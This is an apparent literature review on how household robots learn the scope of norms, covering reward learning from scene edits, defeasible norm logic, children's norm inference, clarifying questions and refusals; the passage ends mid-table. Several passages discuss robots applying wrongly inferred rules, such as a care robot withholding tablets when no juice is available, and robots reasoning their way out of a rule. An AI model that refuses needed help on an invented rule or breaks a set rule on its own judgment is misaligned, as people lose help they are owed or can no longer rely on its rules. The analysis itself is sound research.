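A person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so the robot can't tell from the correction alone which change the person wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by having the robot repeat the same path in a virtual scene while the person moves objects around until the path is acceptable. Only the objects have moved, so the path must have become acceptable because of their new positions.

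One test used a scene with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot had to avoid the laptop but could pass over the cup. From corrections to the arm, no model learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them treated the area around both objects as an area to be avoided. After edits that moved the laptop away, a model that describes each object by its position relative to the gripper learned something close to the right rule. Two models that worked out the relations between objects for themselves overgeneralised by making the forbidden zone too wide.

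A further test asked whether the robot could learn to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The training data consisted of arm movements, half with an open cup and half with a closed one, and the closed-cup movements were labelled "no preference". Without them, the robot would have had no evidence that the lid mattered. The two models that had earlier learned too wide a zone did best on this test, with almost no error for the closed cup.

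The researchers made all the corrections themselves and haven't yet tested whether other people would think of editing a scene. They also had to list properties such as "open" and "fragile" by hand. Still, the idea works in a kitchen without special equipment. A housemate could replace Casey's mug with a spare blue one and tell the robot to go ahead. That contrast would rule out both "leave all mugs" and "leave blue things", if the robot can represent who owns what.

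### Exceptions and changes of mind

Even a rule that starts with the right scope may need to be narrowed later. Casey may say "Don't move my things" on Monday and "You can put my mug in the dishwasher" on Tuesday. A person would take the second statement as an exception to the first. Olson and Forbus's norm-learning program would accept neither statement if it treated them as contradictory evidence about the same behaviour.

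Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, set out a logic for resolving conflicts between norms. "Defeasible" means that a conclusion holds until something overrides it. In their example, a sister said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables."

The logic extends a prohibition to more specific actions. If helping to cook is forbidden, so is helping to cook vegetables, or doing so in boots while it rains. More generally, if doing q always involves doing p, then Forbidden(p) implies Forbidden(q). The logic extends a requirement to more general actions, so if you must wear a helmet on a bike, you must wear head protection. The robot draws these conclusions by default and withdraws them when the same person says something that conflicts. For a prohibition, the conflicting statement must come later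 and concern the same action or a more specific one.

A ban on taking Casey's mug covers taking it with the left gripper or on a Sunday, but it does not logically imply a ban on taking mugs in general or Casey's plate. To extend the ban that far, the robot needs other information, such as the reason the speaker gave.

In Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, the same researchers connect this kind of reasoning to planning. Before an agent carries out a plan, it checks whether the person concerned would consider it permissible. Their example is a patient, Karli, who says "Do not share my medical records" and later allows the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions. Three rules settle conflicts between a person's own statements:

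- A later, narrower permission makes an exception to a prohibition. The agent may tell the husband about prescriptions and nothing else.
- A later prohibition that covers everything a permission covered cancels the permission.
- A narrower prohibition survives a broader permission, whichever came first. If Karli allows the agent to share her records but not to tell her husband about her prescriptions, both statements stand.

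When a person has said nothing relevant, the agent needs a default. Olson and colleagues suggest treating sensitive actions, such as sharing personal information, as forbidden until someone allows them, and simple ones, such as walking, as allowed until someone forbids them. Taking a mug could fit either category, so a designer would have to choose.

They prove that the rules never make one action both permissible and impermissible in the same context, but the proofs can't show that the rules' conclusions match what people mean. Suppose that on Wednesday the robot moves Casey's book and Casey snaps, "Don't move my things!" This later prohibition covers the mug, so it cancels Tuesday's permission. Casey was only repeating the rule, but the robot will now leave the mug dirty until Casey mentions it again. The third rule can cause a similar mistake. If Casey tells the robot in March not to take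 the mug, and in June that it can clear away anything of Casey's, the robot still leaves the mug on the table. In both cases the robot wrongly leaves things alone, which is the better mistake to make with medical records but leaves the table uncleared at home.

The agent also uses norms only to veto plans. The instruction "You must share my health conditions with my children" permits it to share them but does not prompt it to do so. Telling a robot built this way that it must rinse Casey's mug would not make it rinse the mug.

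### The letter and the spirit of a norm

Every method so far tries to find the right boundary for a rule. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a robot that finds this boundary can still get the norm wrong, because norms have unstated limits that competent people grasp. For example, people know not to keep waiting in line at a grocery store when the fire alarm sounds.

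One of their scenarios comes from a real case in Pittsburgh. A delivery robot stopped at a crossing in the middle of a curb cut, the short ramp between pavement and road, and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to cross. The norm about waiting for the light gave it no reason to move. But that norm exists so that people can share the street safely, and its spirit includes not obstructing someone who has no other way through.

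Arnold and Scheutz doubt that either of the usual remedies, praise and blame or added exceptions, would help. Praise and blame mark an action as right or wrong without giving the reason, so a robot trained on them can't tell why people enforced a norm in one case and not in another. Adding exceptions ("wait for the light, but not on a ramp") handles known cases but not unforeseen ones. They conclude that robots need common-sense inference as well as learning from data.

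Telling the robot the reason would help a good deal, though it might not be enough. A robot told to wait "so that everyone can cross safely" would at least have had grounds to back off the ramp.

But a robot can take a reason too literally, too. Suppose Casey's mug is sliding off the table and the robot could catch it. The rule forbids touching the mug, and the stated reason, that it belongs to Casey, seems to support leaving it alone. The robot has to know that people protect belongings for the owner's sake, and that the owner would rather have a touched mug than a broken one. The speaker could add that reason, but the robot would then have to interpret it as well, and people don't give every reason behind a rule in everyday conversation. Knowing the reasons also isn't enough for the robot to weigh one norm against another in an emergency, such as when a fire alarm goes off.

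Language models now supply much of the background knowledge that a robot needs, which weakens Arnold and Scheutz's argument somewhat. They aimed it mainly at systems that learn from rewards and supported it with scenarios, not experiments. A current language model would very probably produce the answer that the robot should catch the mug. FLEX already uses a language model to guess the purpose behind a correction, but it is weakest on personal and unusual preferences, which general background knowledge does not cover.

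A robot that reasons from purposes brings a different risk, because it can find reasons to break a rule. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, 2023) describes how an agent has to respect norms but also depart from them when following them blindly would lead to a worse outcome. Part of a rule's value is that people can count on it. If the robot decides that the mug rule exists so that Casey can finish the coffee, it will take the mug once Casey looks finished.

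It therefore helps if the robot keeps the rule as well as its purpose. Scheutz and Little object that agents trained only on rewards never form norms they could weigh against each other or cite to justify their actions. A robot with an explicit rule can at least tell Casey which rule it broke and why, and Casey can reply that the rule also applies to cold coffee.

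## Can children's norm learning serve as a model for robots?

By age three, children have picked up many rules that nobody ever stated, and they tell other people off for breaking them. A robot that hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" once must also work out a rule that nobody stated, so studying how children do this may help in designing robots that learn norms.

Psychologists can't tell whether a toddler has learned a norm just by watching the toddler copy an adult. The toddler may know only what people usually do, or may just enjoy the action. Researchers therefore let the child watch someone else do the action differently. A child who objects despite having nothing to gain seems to think that the rule applies to other people too.

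### A puppet that plays the game wrongly

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tried this with 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German-speaking daycare centres. In one task, an adult used a bat to push a block across a board until it fell into a gutter, and called this "daxing". The adult also tipped the board so that the block slid into the gutter, but treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max said he would dax, then tipped the board. In the control version, the adult presented the two actions as equally good, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

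The researchers counted protests with normative wording ("It does not go like this!") separately from plain commands ("Take the stick!"), because a command might express only the child's own preference. Three-year-olds used normative wording significantly more often when Max's action was a mistake. Two-year-olds did not, but both age groups protested more at mistakes when the researchers also counted commands.

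In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds learned a game that used building blocks. Max then said either that he was joining the game or that he would rather build, and in both cases he built something with the blocks. The children protested much more when he had said he was joining the game. In a simpler version, 24 two-year-olds showed the same pattern, though they almost never used normative words. The children had learned the rule together with its context, and they could tell from one sentence of Max's whether it applied.

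Children limit rules by place as well. In *Developing an understanding of normativity*, Schmidt and Rakoczy describe an experiment in which an action was correct at one table but not at another. Three-year-olds objected to it only at the table where it was wrong, while two-year-olds did not yet make the distinction.

### Norms that nobody taught

The adult in the daxing study had named the game and pointed out the mistake. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) removed both kinds of help. They showed 64 three-year-olds an adult doing something new with odd objects, such as pushing a block along a board with a suction cup. The adult never named the action or described it as right. Max then reached a similar result in a different way.

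The researchers had the adult either handle the objects confidently, as if they were familiar, or mutter "Huh, what's that?" and seem to make up the action. They also had the adult either call the child by name and make eye contact, or sit at a separate table and ignore everyone.

The second variation tested a theory called natural pedagogy, from the psychologists Csibra and Gergely. They propose that signals such as eye contact or hearing one's name prepare a child to treat what follows as general knowledge, true beyond the present moment. If children rely on these signals to recognise norms, they should protest more when the adult has addressed them. This is how many of the 16 children in each condition protested at least once in four tasks:

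| | Adult seemed to know the objects | Adult seemed to improvise |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the child | 15 | 9 |
| Adult ignored the child | 14 | 8 |

On average, children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know the objects and in 1.13 when the adult seemed to improvise. Whether the adult addressed the children made no difference.

Children also copied the confident adult more faithfully, so they might have objected only because Max did something different from what they had just done. To check this, the researchers looked only at tasks in which the child had copied the action in full. Protest was still more common after the confident demonstration (70% versus 42%).

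More surprisingly, about half of the children objected at least once when Max departed from an action that an adult had apparently just improvised. The warm-up tasks, in which Max made obvious mistakes such as trying to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, may partly explain this. But Schmidt and colleagues also suggested that young children might be "promiscuous normativists", who assume that adults' actions follow rules even without good evidence.

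Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, ran a harder test of this. Three-year-olds happened to see an unfamiliar adult pull junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as nudging a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. When a puppet later handled the junk slightly differently, children protested, whether the adult had first said "Look!" or had paid them no attention. They did not treat the action as a norm when the adult had marked it as an accident.

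The researchers conclude that three-year-olds readily go from "is" to "ought". The accident condition is at least as interesting for a robot designer, because it shows that the children did not turn everything they saw into a rule.

### What seems to set off the inference

Deliberate actions appear to matter most in children's norm learning. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) review earlier evidence that children imitate intentional acts more than unintentional ones before age two. Slightly older children also protest more when a puppet departs from an action someone performed on purpose.

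The apparent purpose of the action matters too. In a study that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three- and five-year-olds learned a sequence of actions that included a useless step. They more often criticised a puppet for skipping the step when the adult had introduced the sequence as a named game than when the adult had emphasised a goal, such as ringing bells. Children seem to distinguish actions that serve a practical goal from actions that are simply how people do things. A robot needs to make the same distinction, which Scheutz and Little's simulated shopper did not.

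Deliberate teaching probably strengthens a norm more than it creates one. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler et al. (2015) showed three-year-olds how to use a new object, either as a lesson or without signs of teaching. A series of new people then used it in other ways. Children protested in both conditions, but those who were given the lesson kept protesting longer as more people ignored the rule. Natural pedagogy therefore looks wrong as an account of how children detect norms in these games, but the teaching signals it describes still affect how firmly children hold those norms.

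Children are also choosy about whom they learn from. Rakoczy, Hamann and colleagues (2010), in *Bigger knows better*, had an adult and another child perform a game-like action in different ways. Three- and four-year-olds preferred to copy the adult. They protested when a puppet did it the other child's way but accepted the adult's way, so they had apparently taken the adult's version as the rule. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2009), in *Young children's selective learning of rule games from reliable and unreliable models*, found that four-year-olds preferred to learn games from someone who had been reliable before, for example by naming familiar objects correctly. Li and colleagues cite evidence that children also conform more to a method they have seen several people use.

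Most of these experiments show children how to do something, whereas a robot reaching for Casey's mug gets an objection. *From imitation to implementation* comes closer to the robot's case. It tested 120 two- and three-year-olds. Some saw an adult enforce a norm after they or someone else made a mistake, and the others only saw the action demonstrated. Seeing the enforcement made both age groups more likely to protest against the same action later, whoever had made the original mistake. Only the three-year-olds extended their protests to a new action.

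This is encouraging for teaching by correction because it suggests that a bystander can learn from a rebuke. The two-year-olds behaved as if the adult had banned one action, while the three-year-olds had learned something broader from the same event. Some of the ability to generalise a correction therefore seems to develop with age, and a robot would not gain it just by being corrected.

### Does a protest show that a child believes in a norm?

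The evidence so far depends on interpreting children's protest correctly, and there are several reasons to doubt that interpretation. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) question how much the method can tell us about what young children understand. A child who protests may simply want the game to continue as before. The 2008 study found that children who stepped in more during the warm-up tasks protested more later, so the measure partly reflects how bold a child is.

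In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) challenges the view, held by many researchers, that humans inherit mental machinery specialised for acquiring and enforcing norms. She argues that early normative behaviour can come from general learning processes found in many species, and that children build an explicit understanding of rules later, by talking and reasoning with other people. On this view, a child who has often enjoyed approval for doing things the adult's way could object to Max without representing any rule.

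The comparison between conditions counts against simple preference, because a child who merely liked one action better should have objected to the other whether or not Max was playing the game. General learning is harder to rule out, because a child could have learned from past approval that announcing a game changes what adults will tolerate. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, still regard spontaneous enforcement as a very good sign that a child understands a norm. They accept that silence shows little, since a quiet child may be shy.

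Engineers can leave some of this dispute unresolved. If ordinary reward learning produces the children's behaviour, a robot might learn the same behaviour without a special norm module, but it would share the weaknesses of other reward-based robots. If children instead store something like a rule, they are more like robots that store explicit norms. Engineers can't choose between these designs based on the experiments.

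Another complaint concerns the use of games. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so protests about daxing provide limited evidence about how children learn to live with other people. It adds that norms in natural play are negotiable and depend on the situation. Rakoczy and colleagues themselves worried in 2008 that games might be special because they are so isolated from the rest of life, whereas property, their example of a more serious institution, depends on many other ideas.

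That worry applies to Casey's mug, but some of the evidence concerns property too. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that three-year-olds protest when a third party destroys or throws away someone's belongings. They object equally whether or not the offender belongs to their own group, but they enforce arbitrary game rules more strongly on members of their group. Children seem to infer who must follow a norm from the kind of norm it is. A robot could do the same, expecting a visitor to respect Casey's belongings but not to know where the family keeps its spoons.

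The evidence also comes from a narrow range of societies. Nearly all the children in the 2008 and 2011 studies were native German speakers from urban daycare centres. Schmidt and Rakoczy note that children in non-Western cultures see even more actions without explanation, which could make them either more willing to infer norms from watching or more selective about it. The reported results don't show which of these happens.

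Later studies extended the findings to other ages and situations. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2019) found early signs of enforcement in toddlers who had learned a simple game with an adult. In their 2023 review, Schmidt and Rakoczy interpret this as evidence that toddlers grasp what two people have agreed to do but do not fully understand that a norm applies to people in general. These studies come largely from the same circle of researchers and use the same protest method, so they answer Heyes less well than an independent measure would.

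### What a robot could borrow

The most useful idea for a robot is to start from a strong assumption that deliberate, confident actions follow a rule, and to exclude accidents, experiments and actions that are merely efficient. This assumption makes learning fast, and it need not do much harm if the robot quickly drops any rule that people ignore.

Suppose a robot sees a housemate carefully put a clean mug upside down on the shelf and becomes 90% sure that this is a household norm. It expects people to put mugs the right way up 5% of the time if the norm exists and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Each mug that somebody puts the right way up without complaint therefore divides the odds in favour of the norm by ten. The odds start at 9 to 1 and fall to 0.9 to 1, or 47%, after one counterexample and to 8% after two. A more cautious robot that started at 50% would be down to 9% after one, so the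 first robot needs only one more observation to become about as doubtful.

Children provide better evidence for the first half of this recipe than for the second. The three-year-olds tested by Butler et al. kept enforcing a norm while one person after another ignored it. Children can also give up a norm too readily. Schmidt et al. (2016) had 96 three-year-olds set up arbitrary rules with puppets. If even one puppet disagreed, the children treated the rule as binding on nobody, including those who had agreed to it, even when 90% of the group was in favour. A robot that copied this would drop a rule about shoes in the hallway as soon as one person in the household objected.

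Evidence that children adapt quickly to new surroundings is more promising. Schroeder, Nelson Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, found that children needed only brief exposure to a new environment to infer how people there treat one another and change their own behaviour. This may be a better model for a robot that moves from one household to another than giving up a rule mid-game, because the old rule can still apply in the old house.

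The calculation with the mugs also assumes that the robot can learn from what people do. A child can usually assume that a game's rules apply to every player, so when an adult breaks one and nobody objects, the child has evidence about what they may do themselves. A household may have different rules for its robot. The robot may see the whole family drink from Casey's mug and still not know whether a machine with a metal gripper may pick it up. Counterexamples from people are therefore much weaker evidence about prohibitions aimed at robots, and the robot would take longer to overcome a strong initial assumption.

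In practice, a robot that copied the child's assumption would also need the child's ability to recognise what people are doing. It would have to tell confident handling from improvisation, and people in a kitchen usually signal the difference less clearly than the experimenters did with their gestures, hums and puzzled remarks. Language-model agents also still learn much less from watching others than from being told a rule.

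### Why the same mistake costs a robot more

Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that children's promiscuous normativity may help them acquire the enormous number of practices in their culture quickly. This works well only if the false norms they also learn do little harm, which is usually the case for a three-year-old. A child who believes that snail shells must be moved with a stick loses nothing by it. The child also protests when anyone does otherwise, which is how psychologists detect the norm, and an adult who hears the protest can reply that it doesn't matter.

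A robot that silently follows a false norm gives people no chance to correct it. Like a child, the robot could mention the rule when it acts on it ("I'm leaving the mugs, because they belong to people"). It should probably not copy children's scolding, because a household might forgive a toddler for telling a guest that she is stirring her tea the wrong way, but would soon switch off a robot that did the same.

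People also rely on robots in ways they don't rely on small children. A care robot that sees a nurse deliberately hand a patient tablets with orange juice might conclude that tablets must come with juice. It may then withhold them on a morning when there is only water. Any robots that share its memory would withhold them too, whereas a child's mistaken rule about snail shells stays mostly with the child.

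The harm from a wrongly inferred norm depends on what the robot does with it. If the robot uses the norm only to choose between equally good ways to do its job, such as which way up to put a mug, a mistake is nearly harmless, and a child's readiness to infer rules from little evidence is a sensible starting point. Refusing an order, withholding something a person needs or correcting somebody else should require stronger evidence, such as an explicit statement of the rule from a person entitled to make it.

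## When should a robot ask what a rule covers?

A robot that has heard "Don't, that's Casey's!" can ask what the speaker meant. One answer could spare it from having to work this out from many more bans and permissions. But questions interrupt people, and a badly chosen one can teach the robot little or suggest that the robot is willing to do something it would refuse.

### Three kinds of question

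Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish three kinds of question, which they call queries. Their robot was learning physical skills such as pouring, but a robot could ask similar questions about the mug:

- A *label query* asks whether one case is acceptable. The robot tipped a box of cereal and asked, "Can I pour cereal like this?" In the kitchen, it might ask, "May I take Casey's plate?"
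- A *feature query* asks which properties matter, such as "Can I pour at different heights?" or "Does it matter whose mug it is?"
- A *demonstration query* asks for an example, such as "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" or "Can you show me what to clear?"

To see which kinds of query people use, the researchers had 12 people learn four made-up tasks from videos and question the experimenter about them. Participants asked about 41 questions each. Feature queries made up 82% of these, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%. Most questions (81%) needed only a yes or no answer.

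In a second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to a humanoid robot called Simon, which asked two scripted questions about each skill. Participants then compared the three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | People who found it the smartest | People who found it the easiest to answer | Average seconds to ask | Average seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 | 10 | 14.1 | 3.3 |
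| Feature | 13 | 5 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Demonstration | 2 | 3 | 7.4 | 24.1 |

Only the ranking for smartness was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that people find label queries easiest. Simon also asked only one kind of question about each skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills rather than the questions. Feature queries took longer to answer partly because a few people needed to hear them again. Without those cases, answers took 4.1 seconds on average, not much longer than answers to label queries.

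A robot has fewer ways to ask about a prohibition. Simon could try a way of pouring cereal to find out whether it was wrong, but if a rule forbids picking up Casey's plate, a robot that picks it up to check has already broken the rule. It has to ask in words before it moves. Asking for a demonstration wouldn't help much, since prohibitions are hard to demonstrate.

A good label query can still eliminate many possible rules. If the answer to "May I take Casey's plate?" is yes, the rule can't cover all of Casey's things or everything with an owner. If the answer is no, a second question about Blake's bowl would show which of those two rules applies.

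Yes-or-no answers can leave out exceptions. One participant told the robot, Simon, yes, then wrote on the questionnaire that the answer held only for a full box of cereal. Some participants didn't trust the robot to understand a longer answer. Language models can now interpret longer answers, so a robot could follow a yes by asking whether it applies always or only sometimes.

### When a question is worth its cost

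Cakmak and colleagues (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, found that people considered a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions than when it only listened. But *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites evidence that constant questions make the interaction undesirable, and a proposal to let the teacher decide when the robot may ask.

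A robot can also decide for itself whether to ask. It should ask if doing so would cause less trouble than it expects from acting on its best guess.

Suppose Casey's mug is on the table and Casey isn't drinking from it. The robot gives a probability of 0.6 to the rule "never touch Casey's things" and 0.4 to "not while Casey is drinking". The penalty is 10 for wrongly touching the mug and 1 for asking. Taking the mug therefore has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Leaving it is a mistake only if the second rule is right, so its expected penalty is 0.4 times the penalty for needless caution.

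| Cost of needless caution | Take the mug | Leave the mug | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | leave it without asking |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | ask |

Whether to ask also depends on the robot's confidence. When needless caution has a penalty of 5, asking is best if the probability of the stricter rule is between 0.1 and 0.8. Outside that range, the robot is sure enough to act on its guess.

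The calculation assumes that the robot will do the right thing once it has an answer. If it had a 10% chance of misunderstanding the answer and doing the wrong thing, the expected loss from asking would be 1 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5) = 1.8, only just below the 2 for leaving the mug.

The table also covers only one morning, but the robot can store an answer and use it every day. Even when the penalty for needless caution is 2, leaving the mug on two mornings carries a penalty of 1.6, while asking once still carries a penalty of 1. A robot that considered each morning separately would never ask and would leave the mug indefinitely. So a robot should ask more readily about a rule it will need again than about a request it will hear only once.

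These values are invented, and a real robot would have to estimate them. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, expect that asking a question will generally be much less burdensome than repairing a wrong physical action. They contrast this with telephone menus, where guessing is more efficient.

### How language-model planners decide to ask

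A language model can be confident and wrong, so a robot can't just ask whenever its planner says it is unsure. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this by calibrating the planner's confidence against tasks with known answers. Their method, KnowNo, uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction:

1. Engineers collect practice tasks and mark the correct action at each step.
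2. The planner treats each step as a multiple-choice question and gives every option a probability. For each task, the engineers record the lowest probability that it gave to a correct action.
3. They choose a success rate, such as 90%, and set a threshold that about 90% of the recorded probabilities reach.
4. In use, the robot keeps every option that passes the threshold. If only one remains, it goes ahead, and if several remain, it asks.

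The aim is to reach the chosen success rate with as little human help as possible. In an example from Ren and colleagues, someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" without saying that they mean the plastic one. If both bowls pass the threshold, the robot asks which to use.

This method controls how often the robot is wrong but doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. Suppose the threshold is 0.25. If the planner gives "leave the mug" 0.6 and "take the mug" 0.4, both pass, and the robot asks even when leaving the mug needlessly would have a cost of only 2. If it gives "take the mug" 0.8 and "leave the mug" 0.2, only the first passes, so the robot takes the mug without asking. With the same costs as before, taking it would have an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and leaving it 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the robot should have asked.

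The success rate also holds only if new tasks resemble the practice tasks. The practice tasks are unlikely to include a rule that exists only in Casey's home, so the guarantee is least dependable for the local norms that a robot most needs to ask about.

Later papers built on KnowNo. *LBAP* (2024) called KnowNo's method a basic baseline and combined the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action was feasible. *CoFineLLM* (2025) kept the calibrated threshold and fine-tuned the language model that does the planning.

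Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, object that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Their robot first generates several possible movements. A learned model predicts what each would do, and a vision-language model describes the results in words and compares them with the instruction. It can also choose "none of the above". After calibration, the robot has three responses:

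- If one movement remains, it carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks a question such as "Did you want it on the left or the right?"
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and correct its movements, then learns from the correction.

This improved results by 30% in ambiguous situations compared with earlier methods that did not calibrate the model's choices. Unlike KnowNo, the system also separates questions that take a person little effort to answer from lessons that take much more. But it has no separate response for something the robot is able to do but not allowed to do. If every way to clear the table involved moving Casey's mug, the robot might ask for a lesson in moving mugs when it needed permission.

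### Asking first or repairing afterwards

If a mistake is easy to undo, a robot can try the most likely option without asking first and wait for a correction. Kim and colleagues built this choice into *LUDIUS*, their November 2026 benchmark. When an instruction is ambiguous, the simulated robot may ask or make one low-risk, reversible attempt. If someone corrects that attempt, the robot must undo it and do what the person wanted. The robot must ask before throwing something away, changing a device's settings or touching anything private. It fails if it asks a question and then ignores the answer.

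The benchmark tests repair separately. In one example, the robot has just picked up a grapefruit drink when a resident says, "I don't drink that anymore." The robot must put it back in the fridge. In another, a resident wanted only the air conditioner turned off, but the robot turned on the heating. It must stop the heating and carry out the correct command.

Current models handle both ambiguous instructions and repair well. These were among the three skills, out of 15, with the highest pass rates, which averaged between 87.8% and 88.8% for the best models from six developers. The three weakest skills, which included keeping track of what other people know, averaged between 63.4% and 67.8%. The small models that Stoyanchev and colleagues tested had much more trouble with interruptions, although that study used different scoring.

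These pass rates don't show how often the models asked, because a robot that guessed correctly could also pass. Repairing a mistake well also helps less with norms than with requests. A robot can fully correct its mistake by putting back an unwanted drink, but if the norm is that nobody touches Casey's mug, putting the mug back doesn't undo the violation.

People can also tell a robot when to ask. In a story that Kim and colleagues generated to train a smaller model, a man called Russell has told his robot that if he says to serve a guest "something", it should ask whether he means food, a drink or both. The robot later remembers this and asks. A household could set a similar rule for Casey's belongings, so the robot wouldn't have to estimate how much its owners mind being interrupted.

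Almost all the evidence so far concerns ordinary ambiguity. Cakmak and Thomaz studied pouring and salting, while KnowNo and its successors work out which object or action a person wants. The *LUDIUS* scores for ambiguity and repair mostly concern requests, and its separate test of norm compliance was harder for the models. In the household editions, norm compliance and three other skills together accounted for 43% of the failures in which the six strongest frontier models chose the wrong thing to do. Appelgren and Lascarides came closer to questions about norms. Their agent asked about colours to decide between two rules, but the rules were about stacking blocks. None of these experiments tested whether a robot could learn what a household norm covers by asking.

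### What a question can imply

People also learn about the robot from its questions. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot shows people several ways to carry dishes and asks which they prefer. People may conclude that the robot is unsure about height if the options differ in height, and that it has already decided to stack the dishes if it stacks them in every option. Similarly, if a robot asks, "Should I put Casey's mug in the sink or the dishwasher?", people may infer that it has already decided it may move the mug.

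Jackson and Williams tested what happens when a robot asks this kind of question about a wrongful command. They recruited 60 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of 58. Participants first watched a video in which a humanoid robot, Pepper, said that an experiment had been running all night on a laboratory computer. They then rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it would be for Pepper to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible Pepper would think it was.

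Next, half the participants watched a person tell Pepper, "Please knock over the computer." There were two computers, so Pepper asked which one to knock over. The other half watched the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "knock over". Everyone then gave both ratings again.

Ratings rose more among people who had watched the "knock over" video. The groups differed by about one standard deviation on both questions, a large effect. The Bayes factor was 331 for what Pepper would think and 310 for participants' own views, meaning that the results were over 300 times more likely if the groups differed than if they did not. The question had apparently made Pepper seem willing to damage a computer and made the damage seem more acceptable to viewers.

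The researchers acknowledge that hearing a person ask for the computer to be knocked over might have changed the ratings, whatever Pepper said. The inspection video can't rule this out because both the request and the question were different. The study also measured ratings right after a short video, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts or changes what people do.

*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* answers part of this objection by changing how DIARC handles ambiguous commands. Before asking anything, the robot simulates every possible meaning of the command and checks whether acting on it would be permissible and feasible. If several meanings pass, it asks only about those. If one passes, it says it assumes the person meant that one and goes ahead. If none passes, it explains why it can't comply. For example, if the robot is told to get "the vase" but may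 not touch the fragile one, it fetches the plastic vase and explains why it didn't get the other.

In a test of the change, 80 people each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office told Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asked whether he meant the green box or the red one. In the other, it said it could not steal either box because stealing was forbidden. People who watched the refusal considered the theft less permissible (Bayes factor 18.7) and were much less likely to think that Pepper would find it permissible (Bayes factor 12,924). They also rated Pepper as more intelligent.

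Since the man made the same request in both videos, Pepper's reply must have caused the difference. But participants gave no ratings beforehand, so the question may have weakened the norm against stealing, or the refusal may have strengthened it. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that a clarifying question can mislead people about what a robot would do, but less conclusive evidence that such a question weakens people's own norms.

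Later work by Williams and collaborators deals with what the robot should say instead. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues presented people with commands that were both wrong and difficult for a robot, such as throwing a cup of hot coffee at someone, and varied how harmful and how difficult the action was. They concluded that a robot should consistently give the moral reason for refusing, even when it also can't do what was asked. A robot that says only that its arm is too weak implies that a stronger robot would obey.

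The refusal should also fit the offence. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a simple model that adds up how much a reply corrects each listener's view of the offence and subtracts the embarrassment it causes. If taking Casey's mug is a 4 out of 10 in seriousness and a guest thinks it is a 1, a reply that conveys a 4 corrects an error of 3. A reply that conveys a 9 leaves the guest with an error of 5, so it does harm even before subtracting the guest's embarrassment. Wen and Williams call the model naive, partly because embarrassment may not grow steadily with the size of the audience.

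A robot can still ask questions about norms, but it should check the norm before it asks about details. If a housemate says "Clear away Casey's mug" and Casey has two, asking "The blue one or the white one?" suggests that the rule no longer matters. The robot could instead ask "Has Casey said I can move it?", which reminds the housemate of the rule while checking for an exception.

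## Can a robot learn a norm from disapproval without words?

When a robot picks up Casey's mug, a housemate may say nothing and only frown, stare or shake their head. Wordless disapproval of this kind takes almost no effort, and people show it whether or not they mean to teach. A robot that understood it could learn without interrupting anyone. To get from a frown to a norm, the robot has to:

1. detect that someone has reacted;
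2. judge whether the reaction is negative;
3. decide which of its actions, if any, caused the reaction;
4. infer the rule that the action broke.

Somebody who says "Don't, that's Casey's!" gives the robot most of the information it needs to work out the norm, whereas a frown shows at best that somebody disapproves of something.

### Working out what a frown is about

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks to see how people react to a faulty robot outside the laboratory (*Signal or 'Noise'*). They made it fail sometimes, for example by not putting a cup under the machine, and it also made unplanned mistakes. The 49 people who used it reacted to 42 of its 43 errors, but their first visible reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became noticeable. The delays varied widely, so a few very slow reactions probably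 raised the average. Even so, a home robot could put away several things before anyone reacted.

Many of the reactions also looked the same whether or not anything had gone wrong:

| Reaction | Share of errors that drew it | Share of interactions where it appeared outside errors |
|---|---|---|
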